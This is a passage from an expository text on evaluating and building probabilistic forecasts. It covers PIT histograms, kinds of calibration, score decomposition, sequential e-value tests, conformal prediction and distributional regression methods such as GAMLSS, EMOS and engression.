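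P(F(Y) ≤ u) = P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = F(F⁻¹(u)) = u.

The argument applies to each forecast separately, so an analyst can put the PIT values of very different forecasts into one histogram and compare it with a flat line. Departures from flatness have typical causes:

- A U shape usually means that the forecasts are too narrow. If the stated standard deviation is half the true one, 26% of PIT values fall in the lowest tenth and 26% in the highest.
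- A hump means that they are too wide. If the stated standard deviation is twice the true one, each of those outer tenths holds only 0.5% of the values.
- A slope means bias. If outcomes tend to be higher than forecast, the histogram rises to the right.

The PIT needs an adjustment for discrete outcomes. If a forecast gives a 60% chance of no rain, every dry day would have a PIT of exactly 0.6. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) instead uses a random value between 0 and 0.6 for a dry day, which restores uniformity.

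*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) considers 10 or 20 bins generally adequate, but *Forecasting* (2020) advises care with small test sets. The earlier backtest gave 20 forecasts one quarter ahead, so with ten bins even an ideal forecaster would leave one bin empty on average. In samples this small, a plot of the CDF of the PIT values against the diagonal is better than a histogram.

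For an ensemble, analysts record the rank of the outcome among the members. If the outcome and the members are all draws from the same distribution, every rank is equally likely. An ensemble of 19 members, for example, has 20 possible ranks, each with a 5% chance. The shapes of the rank histogram have the same meanings as before. An ensemble of five has six possible ranks, so the outcome should fall outside the members' range a third of the time. A user who expects the members to always bracket the outcome would wrongly conclude that the ensemble is too narrow.

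The analyst can also use rank histograms to check whole paths, after reducing each simulated path and the observed one to a single number, such as the planner's four-quarter total.

**Interval coverage.** Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the prediction intervals. In a PIT histogram with 20 bins, the coverage of the central 90% interval is the total area of the middle 18. Forecasts can have correct coverage and still be biased, for example if all the outcomes that miss an 80% interval fall above it. Coverage is also noisy in small samples. If 20 independent forecasts have correct 80% intervals, between 12 and 19 outcomes will fall inside them about 98% of the time, so observed coverage of 60% (12 of 20) would not be strong evidence of a fault.

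### Three kinds of calibration

Gneiting and colleagues suppose that the outcome in each period t is a random draw from a true distribution Gₜ, and that the forecaster issues a predictive distribution Fₜ. They define three kinds of calibration over a long run of forecasts.

| Kind | Condition in the long run |
|---|---|
| Probabilistic | The average of Gₜ(Fₜ⁻¹(u)) is u, for every probability u |
| Marginal | The average of Fₜ(x) equals the average of Gₜ(x), for every threshold x |
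| Exceedance | The average of Gₜ⁻¹(Fₜ(x)) is x, for every threshold x |

Probabilistic calibration means that outcomes fall below the forecast quantiles as often as they should. For example, 10% of outcomes should fall below the 10% quantiles, even if those quantiles differ from one forecast to the next. This is essentially the same as having a flat PIT histogram. Marginal calibration compares average forecast probabilities with observed frequencies at fixed thresholds. If the average forecast probability of inflation above 3% is 20%, inflation should exceed 3% in about 20% of quarters.

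To assess exceedance calibration, one takes each forecast's probability that inflation will be at or below 3 percent and finds the rate at which the true distribution gives the same probability of inflation being at or below it. These rates should average 3 percent. Nobody observes the true distribution, and Gneiting and colleagues found no obvious way to check this condition with data.

A forecaster can satisfy any combination of the three kinds of calibration without the others. Suppose the outcome is normal with mean μ and variance 1, where μ varies around zero. A forecaster who reports a mean of −μ instead of μ expects high values when low ones are likely. These forecasts are still marginally calibrated, because over time they have the same average distribution as the outcomes. They are also exceedance calibrated, but their PIT histogram is far from flat.

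### Four forecasters with flat histograms

Gneiting and colleagues used a simulation of 10,000 cases to show how little a flat PIT histogram proves. In each case, nature draws μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. Four forecasters issue predictive distributions:

- The ideal forecaster knows μ and reports the true distribution.
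- The climatological forecaster knows only the long-run distribution, and always reports a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2.
- The unfocused forecaster knows μ but tosses a coin, and reports an equal mixture of the true distribution and a copy of it shifted up or down by 1.
- Hamill's forecaster, named after the meteorologist who proposed the idea in 2001, passes each task at random to one of three students. One sets the mean 0.5 too high, another sets it 0.5 too low, and the third has the right mean but a variance of 1.69.

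All four PIT histograms are essentially flat, and the intervals have close to the right coverage.

| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% interval | Coverage of 90% interval | Average width of 90% interval | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |

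Hamill's three students all make wrong forecasts, but their errors cancel when averaged. Outcomes fall below the 5% quantile 12.6% of the time for the student who aims too high, and 1.6% of the time for each of the other two. The average is 5.3%, which is close enough to 5% to look correct. Separate histograms for each student would have shown the errors.

Hamill's forecaster and the unfocused forecaster fail a check of marginal calibration because their average forecasts are more spread out than the outcomes. The climatological forecaster passes. Its forecasts are calibrated in both senses that can be checked, but they ignore everything that distinguishes one case from another, and this weakness shows only in the interval widths and the scores.

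Gneiting and colleagues found the same thing with real forecasts when they compared methods on 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington. A naive method added its 19 most recent errors to the latest observation. A more elaborate model also used measurements from nearby weather towers. Both had PIT histograms that looked uniform, and the naive method's 90% intervals had slightly better coverage, at 89.2% against 88.4% for the model. But the naive method's intervals were wider, averaging 7.5 metres per second against 5.3, and its CRPS was worse, at 1.20 against 0.97.

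### Sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting and colleagues concluded from the simulation that forecasters should make their predictive distributions as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. They conjectured that a forecaster who fully achieves this is equivalent to the ideal forecaster, but left open which kind of calibration the claim requires. A flat PIT histogram is not enough, because they constructed forecasts that had one and were sharper than the true distribution.

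Tsyplakov (2014), in *Theoretical guidelines for a partially informed forecast examiner*, proves the principle for a stricter condition, auto-calibration. A forecaster is auto-calibrated if, on the occasions when they issue a given distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. Write S(F, F) for the expected penalty when the forecast F is true. For an auto-calibrated forecaster,

average of S(F, Y) = average of S(F, F).

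The right-hand side depends only on the forecasts and measures their spread. For the CRPS, it is half the average distance between two draws from the forecast. Among auto-calibrated forecasters, the sharpest by this measure therefore has the best expected score. The ideal and climatological forecasters in the simulation are both auto-calibrated, so they can be fairly compared by sharpness.

Tsyplakov doubts that the principle is easy to apply, because real forecasts are rarely perfectly auto-calibrated. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, adds that forecasters may face a trade-off between using more information and avoiding systematic error. Pohle proposes maximizing information and minimizing miscalibration jointly, which also works for point forecasts and somewhat miscalibrated forecasts. This is a better guide in practice because it doesn't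 require showing that a forecaster is calibrated before considering sharpness.

*Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) notes that not everyone accepts the need for sharpness as a separate criterion. It is unnecessary when one-step forecasts use only the past of the series and their PIT values are both uniform and independent over time, because Tsyplakov shows that each forecast is then ideal given that past.

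The result fails once the forecast can use other information. Suppose the true distribution has variance 1, and a forecaster adds random noise with variance 1 to the true mean and reports a variance of 2. The PIT values are still uniform and independent, because the larger stated variance matches the larger errors. The expected log score is 0.35 worse than if the forecaster had reported the true distribution.

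### Splitting the mean score

For yes-or-no events, a reliability diagram plots the observed frequency of the event against the stated probability. Forecasters usually group the probabilities into bins, but the diagram can depend heavily on the choice of bins. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) shows that, for 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 or 11 bins produced drastically different diagrams.

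They replace the bins with isotonic regression, which estimates event frequencies under the single constraint that they never fall as the stated probability rises. Suppose a forecaster gave inflation above 3 percent probabilities of 10%, 30%, 40%, 70% and 90% in five quarters, and the event occurred in the second, fourth and fifth. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Sort the cases by stated probability and write down the outcomes: 0, 1, 0, 1, 1.
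2. Find neighbours that are in the wrong order. Here the second value, 1, is higher than the third, 0.
3. Replace them with their average, which gives 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.
4. Repeat until no value is lower than the one before it. In this example, one step is enough.

The diagram plots these recalibrated probabilities against the original ones. Flat stretches serve as bins, and the data determine where they lie.

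The recalibrated probabilities also split the mean score into three parts. In the example, the Brier score is 0.152 for the original forecasts and 0.100 for the recalibrated ones. A constant forecast of 60%, the overall frequency of the event, scores 0.240. Then

- miscalibration is 0.152 − 0.100 = 0.052, the improvement from recalibrating,
- discrimination is 0.240 − 0.100 = 0.140, the advantage of the recalibrated forecasts over the constant,
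- uncertainty is 0.240, the score of the constant itself.

The mean score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. This holds exactly for any proper score, and miscalibration and discrimination are never negative. With so few cases, the regression partly fits noise, which inflates both. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore add bands to the diagram that show how far a calibrated forecaster's curve could depart from the diagonal by chance.

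| Rain forecast for Niamey | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Centre ensemble, 52 members | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Same ensemble after statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Climatology | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
| Logistic regression on past data | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

The raw ensemble, from a world-leading weather centre, scored worse than a constant forecast would have. Splitting the score into components shows that the problem was miscalibration, since the ensemble was better than climatology at telling rainy cases from dry ones (discrimination). When it gave rain a chance of between 40% and 81%, rain fell 48% of the time. Statistical correction removed most of the miscalibration, but also some of the discrimination.

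Splitting the score of a full predictive distribution is harder, because the analyst would have to estimate how outcomes are distributed after each distinct forecast. Examining one threshold or quantile at a time is more practical, and *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) extends the isotonic method to quantiles and means. Pohle used a different estimator for mean forecasts of US inflation and growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Forecasts for the next quarter were much less accurate than those for the current quarter. Pohle found no sign of miscalibration and attributed the drop in accuracy to a lack of information, which recalibration can't fix.

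### Testing calibration over time

Standard tests of uniformity assume that PIT values are independent, which is reasonable for one-step forecasts that use all available information. Forecasts several steps ahead can have correlated PIT values and correlated errors even if the forecasts are ideal.

Positive correlation makes false alarms more likely, as in the test of mean scores. Suppose the 80% intervals of 100 forecasts made four quarters ahead contain only 70% of outcomes. If hits and misses were independent, the standard error of the coverage would be 4 percentage points, and the shortfall would be 2.5 standard errors. With the same correlations as in the mean-score example, the standard error is 7.4 points and the shortfall only 1.4 standard errors. *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence* (2018) modifies tests of rank histograms to allow for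 such dependence under fairly general assumptions.

The PIT values of one-step forecasts should be uncorrelated as well as uniform, and a histogram cannot show whether they are correlated. If high values tend to follow high values, the forecaster has failed to learn from recent errors. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) tests the two properties separately. It checks uniformity with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the CDF of the PIT values and the uniform CDF, and it checks for autocorrelation with the Ljung–Box test. A test by Berkowitz checks both properties together.

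These tests also require the analyst to fix the sample size in advance. An analyst who runs a standard 5% test after each of ten equal batches of data, and stops at the first rejection, has about a 19% chance of rejecting a calibrated forecaster. But waiting until the end of the year can miss biases that cancel out. Arnold and colleagues describe a forecast that is biased in one direction for half the year and in the other direction for the rest, which leaves the full-year histogram close to flat.

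They propose tests based on e-values, which stay valid however often the analyst looks. An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if the forecaster is calibrated. It can be understood as the payoff of a fair bet. An analyst starts with 1 euro and bets against calibration:

1. Before each outcome, choose a density f on the interval from 0 to 1, using only earlier PIT values. If these have mostly been high, f(z) = 2z is a reasonable choice.
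2. When the outcome arrives, multiply the capital by f at the new PIT value. With this choice, a PIT of 0.95 multiplies it by 1.9, and a PIT of 0.42 multiplies it by 0.84.
3. Reject calibration at the 5% level if the capital ever reaches 20 euros.

If the PIT values are uniform and independent, each bet has an average payoff of 1, so no betting strategy makes a profit on average. The capital then has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, even if the analyst continues forever. In practice, Arnold and colleagues fit a beta density to the earlier PIT values, which can be sloped, humped or U-shaped. In their simulations, the tests had power competitive with that of established tests that do not allow repeated looks.

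The test needs a correction for forecasts made several steps ahead. For forecasts four quarters ahead, the analyst runs four bets, each on every fourth quarter, and averages their capital. To allow rejection at any time, Arnold and colleagues average the highest capital each bet has reached, and that average must be about 75 instead of 20. This makes the test slower to detect problems at long horizons.

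### Recalibration

If past PIT values show a stable pattern, analysts can use it to correct future forecasts. If F is the original forecast CDF and R is the CDF of the past PIT values, the recalibrated CDF is R(F(y)). For example, if 26% of past outcomes fell at or below the forecasts' 10% quantiles, the new forecast assigns a 26% probability to outcomes at or below the old 10% quantile.

This correction fixes the average error, as long as the pattern continues, but not other errors. Tsyplakov tested it on an equal mixture of two forecasts whose overall spread was wrong. Correcting the spread improved the expected log score only from 1.612 to 1.596. Also using a predictor to correct the mean brought it to 1.525, while a forecast with full information scored 1.484. In samples of 200, three standard checks of the second correction flagged a problem only about 5% of the time, as they would for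 a perfect forecast. A test that compared the forecasts' actual scores with the scores expected if their probabilities were correct flagged a problem 62% of the time.

### Conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction turns any point forecast into an interval with a coverage guarantee. For an 80% interval and 19 held-back cases, the steps are:

1. Fit the model to one part of the data.
2. Use it to forecast the 19 held-back cases and record the absolute errors.
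3. Sort the errors and take the 16th smallest. In general, with n errors and a permitted miss rate α, take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Add this error to the next point forecast, and subtract it, to get the two ends of the interval.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so it has a 16 in 20 chance of being no larger than the 16th smallest of the others. The guarantee holds for any error distribution and even if the model is poor, although a poor model produces wide intervals. In *CBMA*, Bhagwat, Jiang and Kong (2025) combine a related conformal method with BMA and prove that the resulting sets approach the smallest possible size if one of the candidate models is true.

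Time series are rarely exchangeable, because large errors cluster in volatile periods and relationships between variables change over time. The next error is therefore more like recent errors than those from ten years ago. If normally distributed errors double in size after the calibration period, an 80% interval covers only 48% of outcomes.

Adaptive conformal inference, which *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) introduced, adjusts the intervals after every outcome. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, analyse a version that updates the half-width q directly:

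new q = old q + η × (miss − α),

where miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the steps. With α = 0.2 and η = 0.1, a miss widens the interval by 0.08 on each side and a hit narrows it by 0.02. The two balance when there is one miss for every four hits.

The long-run miss rate approaches α for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary chose, provided that the errors have an upper limit B. The value of q must fall once it exceeds B, because misses are then impossible, and must rise once it is below zero, because every outcome is then a miss. This keeps q within a bounded range, so the sum of its past changes is also bounded, and the number of misses can differ from the target by at most (B + η)/η. If B is 2 and η is 0.1, the limit is 21 misses, which is 2.1 percentage points over 1,000 forecasts. Over 100 forecasts it is 21 percentage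 points, so the bound guarantees very little.

A forecaster with no knowledge of the series could achieve exactly 80% coverage by issuing an infinitely wide interval four times out of five and an empty one the fifth time. Long-run coverage therefore needs to be reported with a proper score such as the interval score, which would penalize these intervals heavily.

Controlling average coverage very tightly also distorts the intervals. Over 1,000 independent forecasts, the coverage of perfect 80% intervals would typically differ from 80% by about 1.3 percentage points through luck. A method that must stay closer to 80% than this has to adjust its intervals to make up for past luck. Gui and colleagues express the requirement as a limit on the coverage error that shrinks in proportion to T^(−β), where T is the number of forecasts. For independent and identically distributed data, they prove that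 the requirement worsens the rate at which errors accumulate only when β exceeds 1/2. Adaptive conformal inference with constant steps corresponds to β = 1, so its coverage keeps fluctuating even when the distribution of the data does not change. Their own method uses ordinary split conformal intervals and overrides them only when the average is about to leave the permitted range.

### Coverage in particular conditions

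None of these guarantees ensures correct coverage under the specific conditions a user may care about most. Suppose 80% intervals contain 90% of outcomes in calm quarters and 50% in turbulent ones. If three quarters in four are calm, overall coverage is exactly 80%, even though the intervals miss half the outcomes in turbulent quarters, when decisions are hardest. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds on coverage over shorter stretches of time, which help if turbulent quarters occur close together but not if the conditions of interest are scattered across the record, as holidays are.

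The direct remedy is to compute coverage and PIT histograms separately for each condition. As with scores, the analyst must define the groups by what was known on the forecast date, such as recent volatility, not by the outcome. The sample size also limits the number of groups. Eighty forecasts split four ways leave 20 in each group, and a correct 80% interval could easily show 65% coverage in one of them. Tsyplakov points out that no examiner can test every condition, and advises testing the forecast against the best rival one can find or build.

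## Distributional regression

Ordinary linear regression already produces a predictive distribution. With one predictor x, it assumes

y = β₀ + β₁x + e,

where the error e follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and the same standard deviation σ in every period. The forecast for a new x is then a normal distribution with mean β₀ + β₁x and standard deviation σ. The predictor shifts this distribution up or down but never changes its width.

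Suppose the errors in forecasting inflation have a standard deviation of 0.5 in calm quarters and 1 in turbulent ones, and three quarters in four are calm. A regression with a single σ would estimate it at about 0.66. Its 80% intervals would contain 91% of outcomes in calm quarters and only 60% in turbulent ones. The remedy is a second equation, for the standard deviation:

log σ = γ₀ + γ₁x.

The logarithm keeps σ positive whatever the coefficients are. It also makes the effects multiplicative, so if γ₁ is 0.2, each extra unit of x raises the standard deviation by 22%.

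*Distributional Regression for Data Analysis* (Klein, 2024) illustrates the difference with a weight-for-height score for about 1,500 children in the Nigerian state of Kano. Low scores indicate acute malnutrition. Two normal models let the mean depend on age and sex, but only one also let the standard deviation depend on them. That model had the better Akaike information criterion (5,428 against 5,462), a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters and for which lower is better. The model with constant spread underestimated the risk of severe malnutrition, especially for children under 10 months, and overestimated it for those over 40 months.

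### GAMLSS: an equation for every parameter

Rigby and Stasinopoulos (2005), in *Generalized additive models for location, scale and shape*, extended this idea to distributions of almost any form. In a GAMLSS, the analyst chooses a family of distributions D, usually with up to four parameters, and writes an equation for each:

Y ~ D(μ, σ, ν, τ)

g₁(μ) = β₁ + f₁₁(x₁) + f₁₂(x₂) + …

g₂(σ) = β₂ + f₂₁(x₁) + f₂₂(x₂) + …

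g₃(ν) = β₃ + f₃₁(x₁) + f₃₂(x₂) + …

g₄(τ) = β₄ + f₄₁(x₁) + f₄₂(x₂) + …

Here μ sets the location of the distribution and σ sets its scale. The parameters ν and τ set its shape, typically its skewness and the weight of its tails. The link functions g keep each parameter within its permitted range; for example, a logarithmic link keeps σ positive. The functions f can be straight lines or smooth curves, and each equation can have its own predictors.

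Electricity prices can spike or fall below zero, so the shape of their distribution may need its own equation. Ciarreta, Muniain and Zarraga (2026), in *A distributional modelling approach with application to electricity price forecasting*, model Spanish prices with the four-parameter Johnson's SU distribution. In their fullest version, all four parameters depend on predictors such as demand and renewable generation, so a windy day can change the probability of an extreme price as well as the expected price.

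**Fitting the equations.** Stasinopoulos, Kneib and colleagues, in *Generalized Additive Models for Location, Scale and Shape*, a book by the developers of the method, cover penalized likelihood, Bayesian inference and boosting. Penalized likelihood chooses the coefficients that maximize

Σ log f(yᵢ | μᵢ, σᵢ, νᵢ, τᵢ) − a penalty for rough curves.

Without the penalty, this is the same as minimizing the log score on the training data. The standard algorithm improves one parameter's equation at a time while it holds the others fixed. For a normal distribution with a log link for σ, it amounts to the following:

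1. Fit the mean by least squares and start with a constant σ.
2. For each case, take the error eᵢ and compute zᵢ = log σᵢ + ½(eᵢ²/σᵢ² − 1).
3. Regress z on the predictors of the spread. The fitted values are the new log σᵢ.
4. Refit the mean, giving each case the weight 1/σᵢ², and return to step 2 until the estimates settle.

An error twice the current σ raises z by 1.5, and an error of zero lowers it by 0.5. Cases with large errors therefore raise the estimated spread for similar predictor values.

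Bayesian sampling adds prior distributions and draws many plausible sets of coefficients to average over. Klein reports that confidence intervals from penalized likelihood often cover the true effects less frequently than they should, perhaps because of the software, while Bayesian intervals had accurate coverage in simulations.

Boosting starts with constant parameters and, at each step, adds to the equations a fraction of the effect of whichever predictor improves the fit most. *Extending Statistical Boosting* (2014) describes how the GAMLSS version cycles through the distribution's parameters. *gamboostLSS* (Hofner, Mayr and Schmid, 2014) points out that if the analyst stops early enough, weak predictors never enter, so the method selects variables while it fits. Boosting can also handle more predictors than observations, but it gives no standard errors.

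*A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) notes that a GAMLSS requires the analyst to specify the distribution, the link functions and the estimation procedure. The choice of distribution matters most in the tails. An outcome more than four standard deviations above the mean has a probability of about 1 in 32,000 under a normal distribution, but about 1 in 560 under a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation. A few hundred observations may not be enough to distinguish the two distributions, yet a risk manager would act very differently on the two forecasts.

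Flexible families can also be hard to fit. Ciarreta and colleagues dropped several candidate distributions because the algorithm did not converge. Klein considers it infeasible to compare every combination of family and predictors, and instead recommends using residual plots to choose the family, information criteria to choose the predictors, and proper scores to judge the forecasts.

### EMOS, the simplest case in weather forecasting

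Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) applies the two-equation normal model to a weather ensemble. If m is the mean of the ensemble and S² its variance, the predictive distribution is

Y ~ N(a + b·m, c + d·S²).

The first equation corrects bias in the ensemble mean, and the second converts the ensemble's spread into a realistic forecast variance. Suppose past temperature forecasts give a = 0.5, b = 0.95, c = 1 and d = 0.8, and today's ensemble mean is 10 degrees. The predictive mean is then 0.5 + 0.95 × 10 = 10 degrees.

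| | Members disagree | Members agree closely |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble variance | 4 | 0.25 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 2 | 0.5 |
| Predictive variance | 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2 | 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1.2 |
| Predictive standard deviation | 2.05 | 1.10 |
| 80% prediction interval | 7.4 to 12.6 | 8.6 to 11.4 |
| Probability of more than 12 degrees | 16% | 3% |

The ensemble's standard deviation is four times as large in the first case as in the second, but the predictive standard deviation is less than twice as large. The constant c represents errors that remain even when all the members agree, for example because they share the same faulty physics. The coefficient d measures how much the spread helps to predict the size of the error. If the spread doesn't help, the estimate of d will be near zero, and EMOS becomes ordinary regression with constant variance.

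Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, introduced EMOS using the five-member Pacific Northwest ensemble that also served as an example for scoring rules. For sea-level pressure, the correlation between the ensemble variance and the squared error of the ensemble mean was 0.33 over the first half of 2000. In one 40-day training period it was only 0.11, and the estimate of d, the coefficient on the ensemble variance, was zero.

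Their version gives each member its own coefficient, so the mean is a + b₁X₁ + … + b₅X₅. On 25 May 2000 the coefficients were 0.38, 0.36, −0.16, 0.01 and 0.29. Three of the members started from analyses by the same weather centre, and the correlations between their forecasts were 0.93 to 0.97, so the regression could not separate their contributions reliably. The third member's negative coefficient therefore does not mean that it was worse than useless. A variant that sets negative coefficients to zero and refits kept only one of the three related members, and forecast equally well. For ensembles whose members are interchangeable, separate coefficients make no sense and the ensemble mean is the natural predictor.

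### Fitting by likelihood or by CRPS

Maximum likelihood minimizes the log score on the training data, but any other proper score can be used instead. Gneiting and colleagues preferred the CRPS. In their temperature forecasts, intervals meant to contain 66.7% of outcomes contained 72.7% after fitting by likelihood and 68.6% after fitting by CRPS. The CRPS intervals were also narrower, at 5.4 degrees wide on average, compared with 5.9 for the likelihood intervals.

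With enough data and the right family of distributions, both methods find the true coefficients. They differ when the family is wrong. Suppose 90% of forecast errors come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and 10% from one with standard deviation 3, but the analyst fits a single normal distribution. With unlimited data, the results would be:

| | Fitted standard deviation | Coverage of 80% interval | Coverage of 98% interval |
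|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 1.34 | 87% | 97% |
| CRPS | 1.12 | 80% | 95% |

Fitting by maximum likelihood widens the whole distribution to accommodate occasional large errors, which makes the central intervals too wide. Fitting by CRPS gives the 80% interval the right coverage, but more than twice as many outcomes fall outside the 98% interval as should. A normal distribution can't match both the centre and the tails of these errors, whichever score the analyst uses.

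In *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*, Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018) found this pattern in temperature forecasts for an Alpine site. With a normal distribution, the likelihood fit had a humped PIT histogram. The CRPS fit was better in the middle but had extra peaks near both ends. When they switched to a Student's t distribution, whose tail weight they estimated from the data, the two fits became almost identical and the histograms nearly flat. They also ran 1,000 simulations, each with 5,000 cases from a logistic distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. When they fitted the correct family, both methods recovered the true coefficients, and the likelihood estimates varied slightly less.

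Fitting the model with both likelihood and CRPS is therefore an easy way to check the choice of distributional family. If the results differ noticeably, the analyst should try another family before choosing which score to optimize. Likelihood is more efficient when the family fits well, while CRPS is a reasonable compromise when it doesn't and the central part of the distribution matters most.

### Quantile regression

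Quantile regression avoids choosing a family by modelling each quantile directly. At a probability level α, the analyst writes the quantile as

q(x) = β₀(α) + β₁(α)x

and chooses the coefficients that minimize the average pinball loss. The newspaper seller, for example, needs only the fit at the 75% level. To approximate the whole distribution, one repeats the fit at many levels.

Quantile regressions that are fitted separately can contradict each other. Suppose the fitted 80% quantile of inflation is 2 + 0.3x and the 90% quantile is 2.4 + 0.1x. The lines cross at x = 2, and at x = 4 the 80% quantile is 3.2, which is higher than the 90% quantile of 2.8. Any two lines that are not parallel cross somewhere, but this matters in practice only if they cross within the range of x that the forecaster will meet. Sorting the forecast quantiles into increasing order removes the contradiction at a given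 x. Other methods estimate the quantiles jointly and constrain them to be in the right order.

Quantile regression assumes that the chosen form, here a straight line, holds for each quantile. Its estimates are less reliable in the tails, where there are few observations. In 80 quarters of data, fewer than one outcome on average would exceed the true 99% quantile, so the estimate depends on one or two extreme quarters. Quantile regression also gives no probabilities beyond the highest level fitted, so a forecaster who needs them must add a separate model for the tail.

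Quantile regression forests replace the lines with decision trees. Each tree splits the past cases into groups with similar predictors, and the method gives most weight to those that most often share a group with the new case. The forecast CDF at any threshold is the total weight of past cases with outcomes at or below that threshold. The quantiles cannot cross, but none can exceed the largest outcome in the training data.

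### Transformation models

A transformation model assumes that some increasing function of the outcome follows a simple distribution, such as the standard normal. Its CDF is

F(y | x) = Φ(h(y | x)),

where h increases with y and the data determine its shape. Ordinary linear regression is the special case h(y | x) = (y − β₀ − β₁x)/σ. A more flexible version is h(y | x) = a(y) − βx, where a is an increasing curve. If a(3) = 1 and β = 0.5, the probability of inflation at or below 3 percent is Φ(0.5) = 69% when x is 1 and Φ(0) = 50% when x is 2.

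In this version the predictor shifts the transformed outcome but does not change its spread. Siegfried, Kook and Hothorn (2022) add a second equation for the scale in *Distribution-Free Location-Scale Regression*. The result resembles a GAMLSS, except that the analyst estimates the transformation from the data instead of choosing a family. They also derive the likelihood for discrete and censored outcomes, such as demand on days when the newspapers sell out.

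Because h increases with y, the quantiles cannot cross. In the malnutrition data, Klein obtained similar quantiles from a transformation model and from separate quantile regressions, which happened not to cross either. The effects in a transformation model are harder to interpret, because a coefficient refers to the transformed outcome. The data also do not determine the curve a(y) beyond the largest observed outcome, so the probabilities there still depend on how the analyst extends the curve and on the reference distribution.

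### Isotonic distributional regression

In *Isotonic Distributional Regression*, Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting (2019) make only one assumption about how the outcome depends on the predictor, which is that a higher predictor value never lowers the probability that the outcome exceeds any given threshold. For instance, if a weather model forecasts more rain, every quantile of the actual rainfall should be at least as high.

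The estimate applies the averaging algorithm for reliability diagrams separately at each threshold. Suppose x was 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four past cases, and the outcomes were 1, 3, 2 and 4. The probability of an outcome at or below a threshold must not rise with x, so the method averages neighbours wherever it does:

| Threshold | Outcome at or below it? (1 = yes) | Estimated probabilities |
|---|---|---|
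| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The second column of probabilities gives the forecast for x = 2, which is a 50% chance that the outcome is 2 and a 50% chance that it is 3.

With one predictor, the method needs no tuning. Henzi and colleagues prove that exactly one of the estimates that respect the order has the lowest average CRPS on the training data. On the same data, this estimate is also optimal for the pinball loss at every level and for the threshold-weighted CRPS. They recommend the method as a benchmark for more elaborate ones. With several predictors, the analyst must decide which cases are comparable, for example by ranking one case above another only if none of its predictor values is lower.

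The example also shows a weakness of the method. At x = 4, the forecast gives the value 4 a 100% chance because only one past case has an x that high. More data reduce this problem, but the forecast can never assign probability to an outcome that has not occurred before, so a new record would have an infinite log score. The method's flexibility also slows learning. *Risk Bounds For Distributional Regression* (2025) shows that the expected estimation error, measured by the CRPS, shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3). Eight times as much data therefore cuts the error to a quarter, whereas with a correct parametric model it would fall to about an eighth.

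### Engression

In *Engression*, Shen and Meinshausen (2023) train a neural network to produce random draws from the predictive distribution. The network takes the predictors x and a random number ε, and returns g(x, ε). A thousand values of ε with the same x give a thousand possible outcomes. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the energy score. When the outcome is a single variable, the trained network approximates the conditional quantile function (*Emputation*, 2026).

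Shen and Meinshausen are mainly interested in extrapolation, meaning forecasts for values of x outside the training data. Trees predict a constant there, and ordinary networks can do almost anything. Engression can do better if the noise enters before the nonlinear function:

y = g(x + η) instead of y = g(x) + η.

Suppose electricity demand depends on the temperature people experience, which differs randomly by a degree or two from the temperature at the weather station. Even if the station has never recorded more than 30 degrees, some of the demand recorded at 30 reflects an experienced temperature of 32. The upper part of the demand distribution at 30 degrees therefore contains information about g above 30 degrees, which a regression for the mean alone would discard.

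Shen and Meinshausen prove that engression can recover g beyond the range of the data if g is strictly increasing or decreasing and the noise is added before g is applied. More noise extends the range over which g can be recovered. If the noise is added after g is applied, the data contain no information about g outside the observed range. In the quadratic models they analyse, engression then reverts to a straight line. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) applies a similar approach to combinations of predictors that never occurred together in training.

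Rare events remain difficult to forecast because the CRPS penalizes errors in the far tail only lightly. A sample of 1,000 draws will also contain no instance of a 1 in 1,000 event more than a third of the time.

### Using the past of the series

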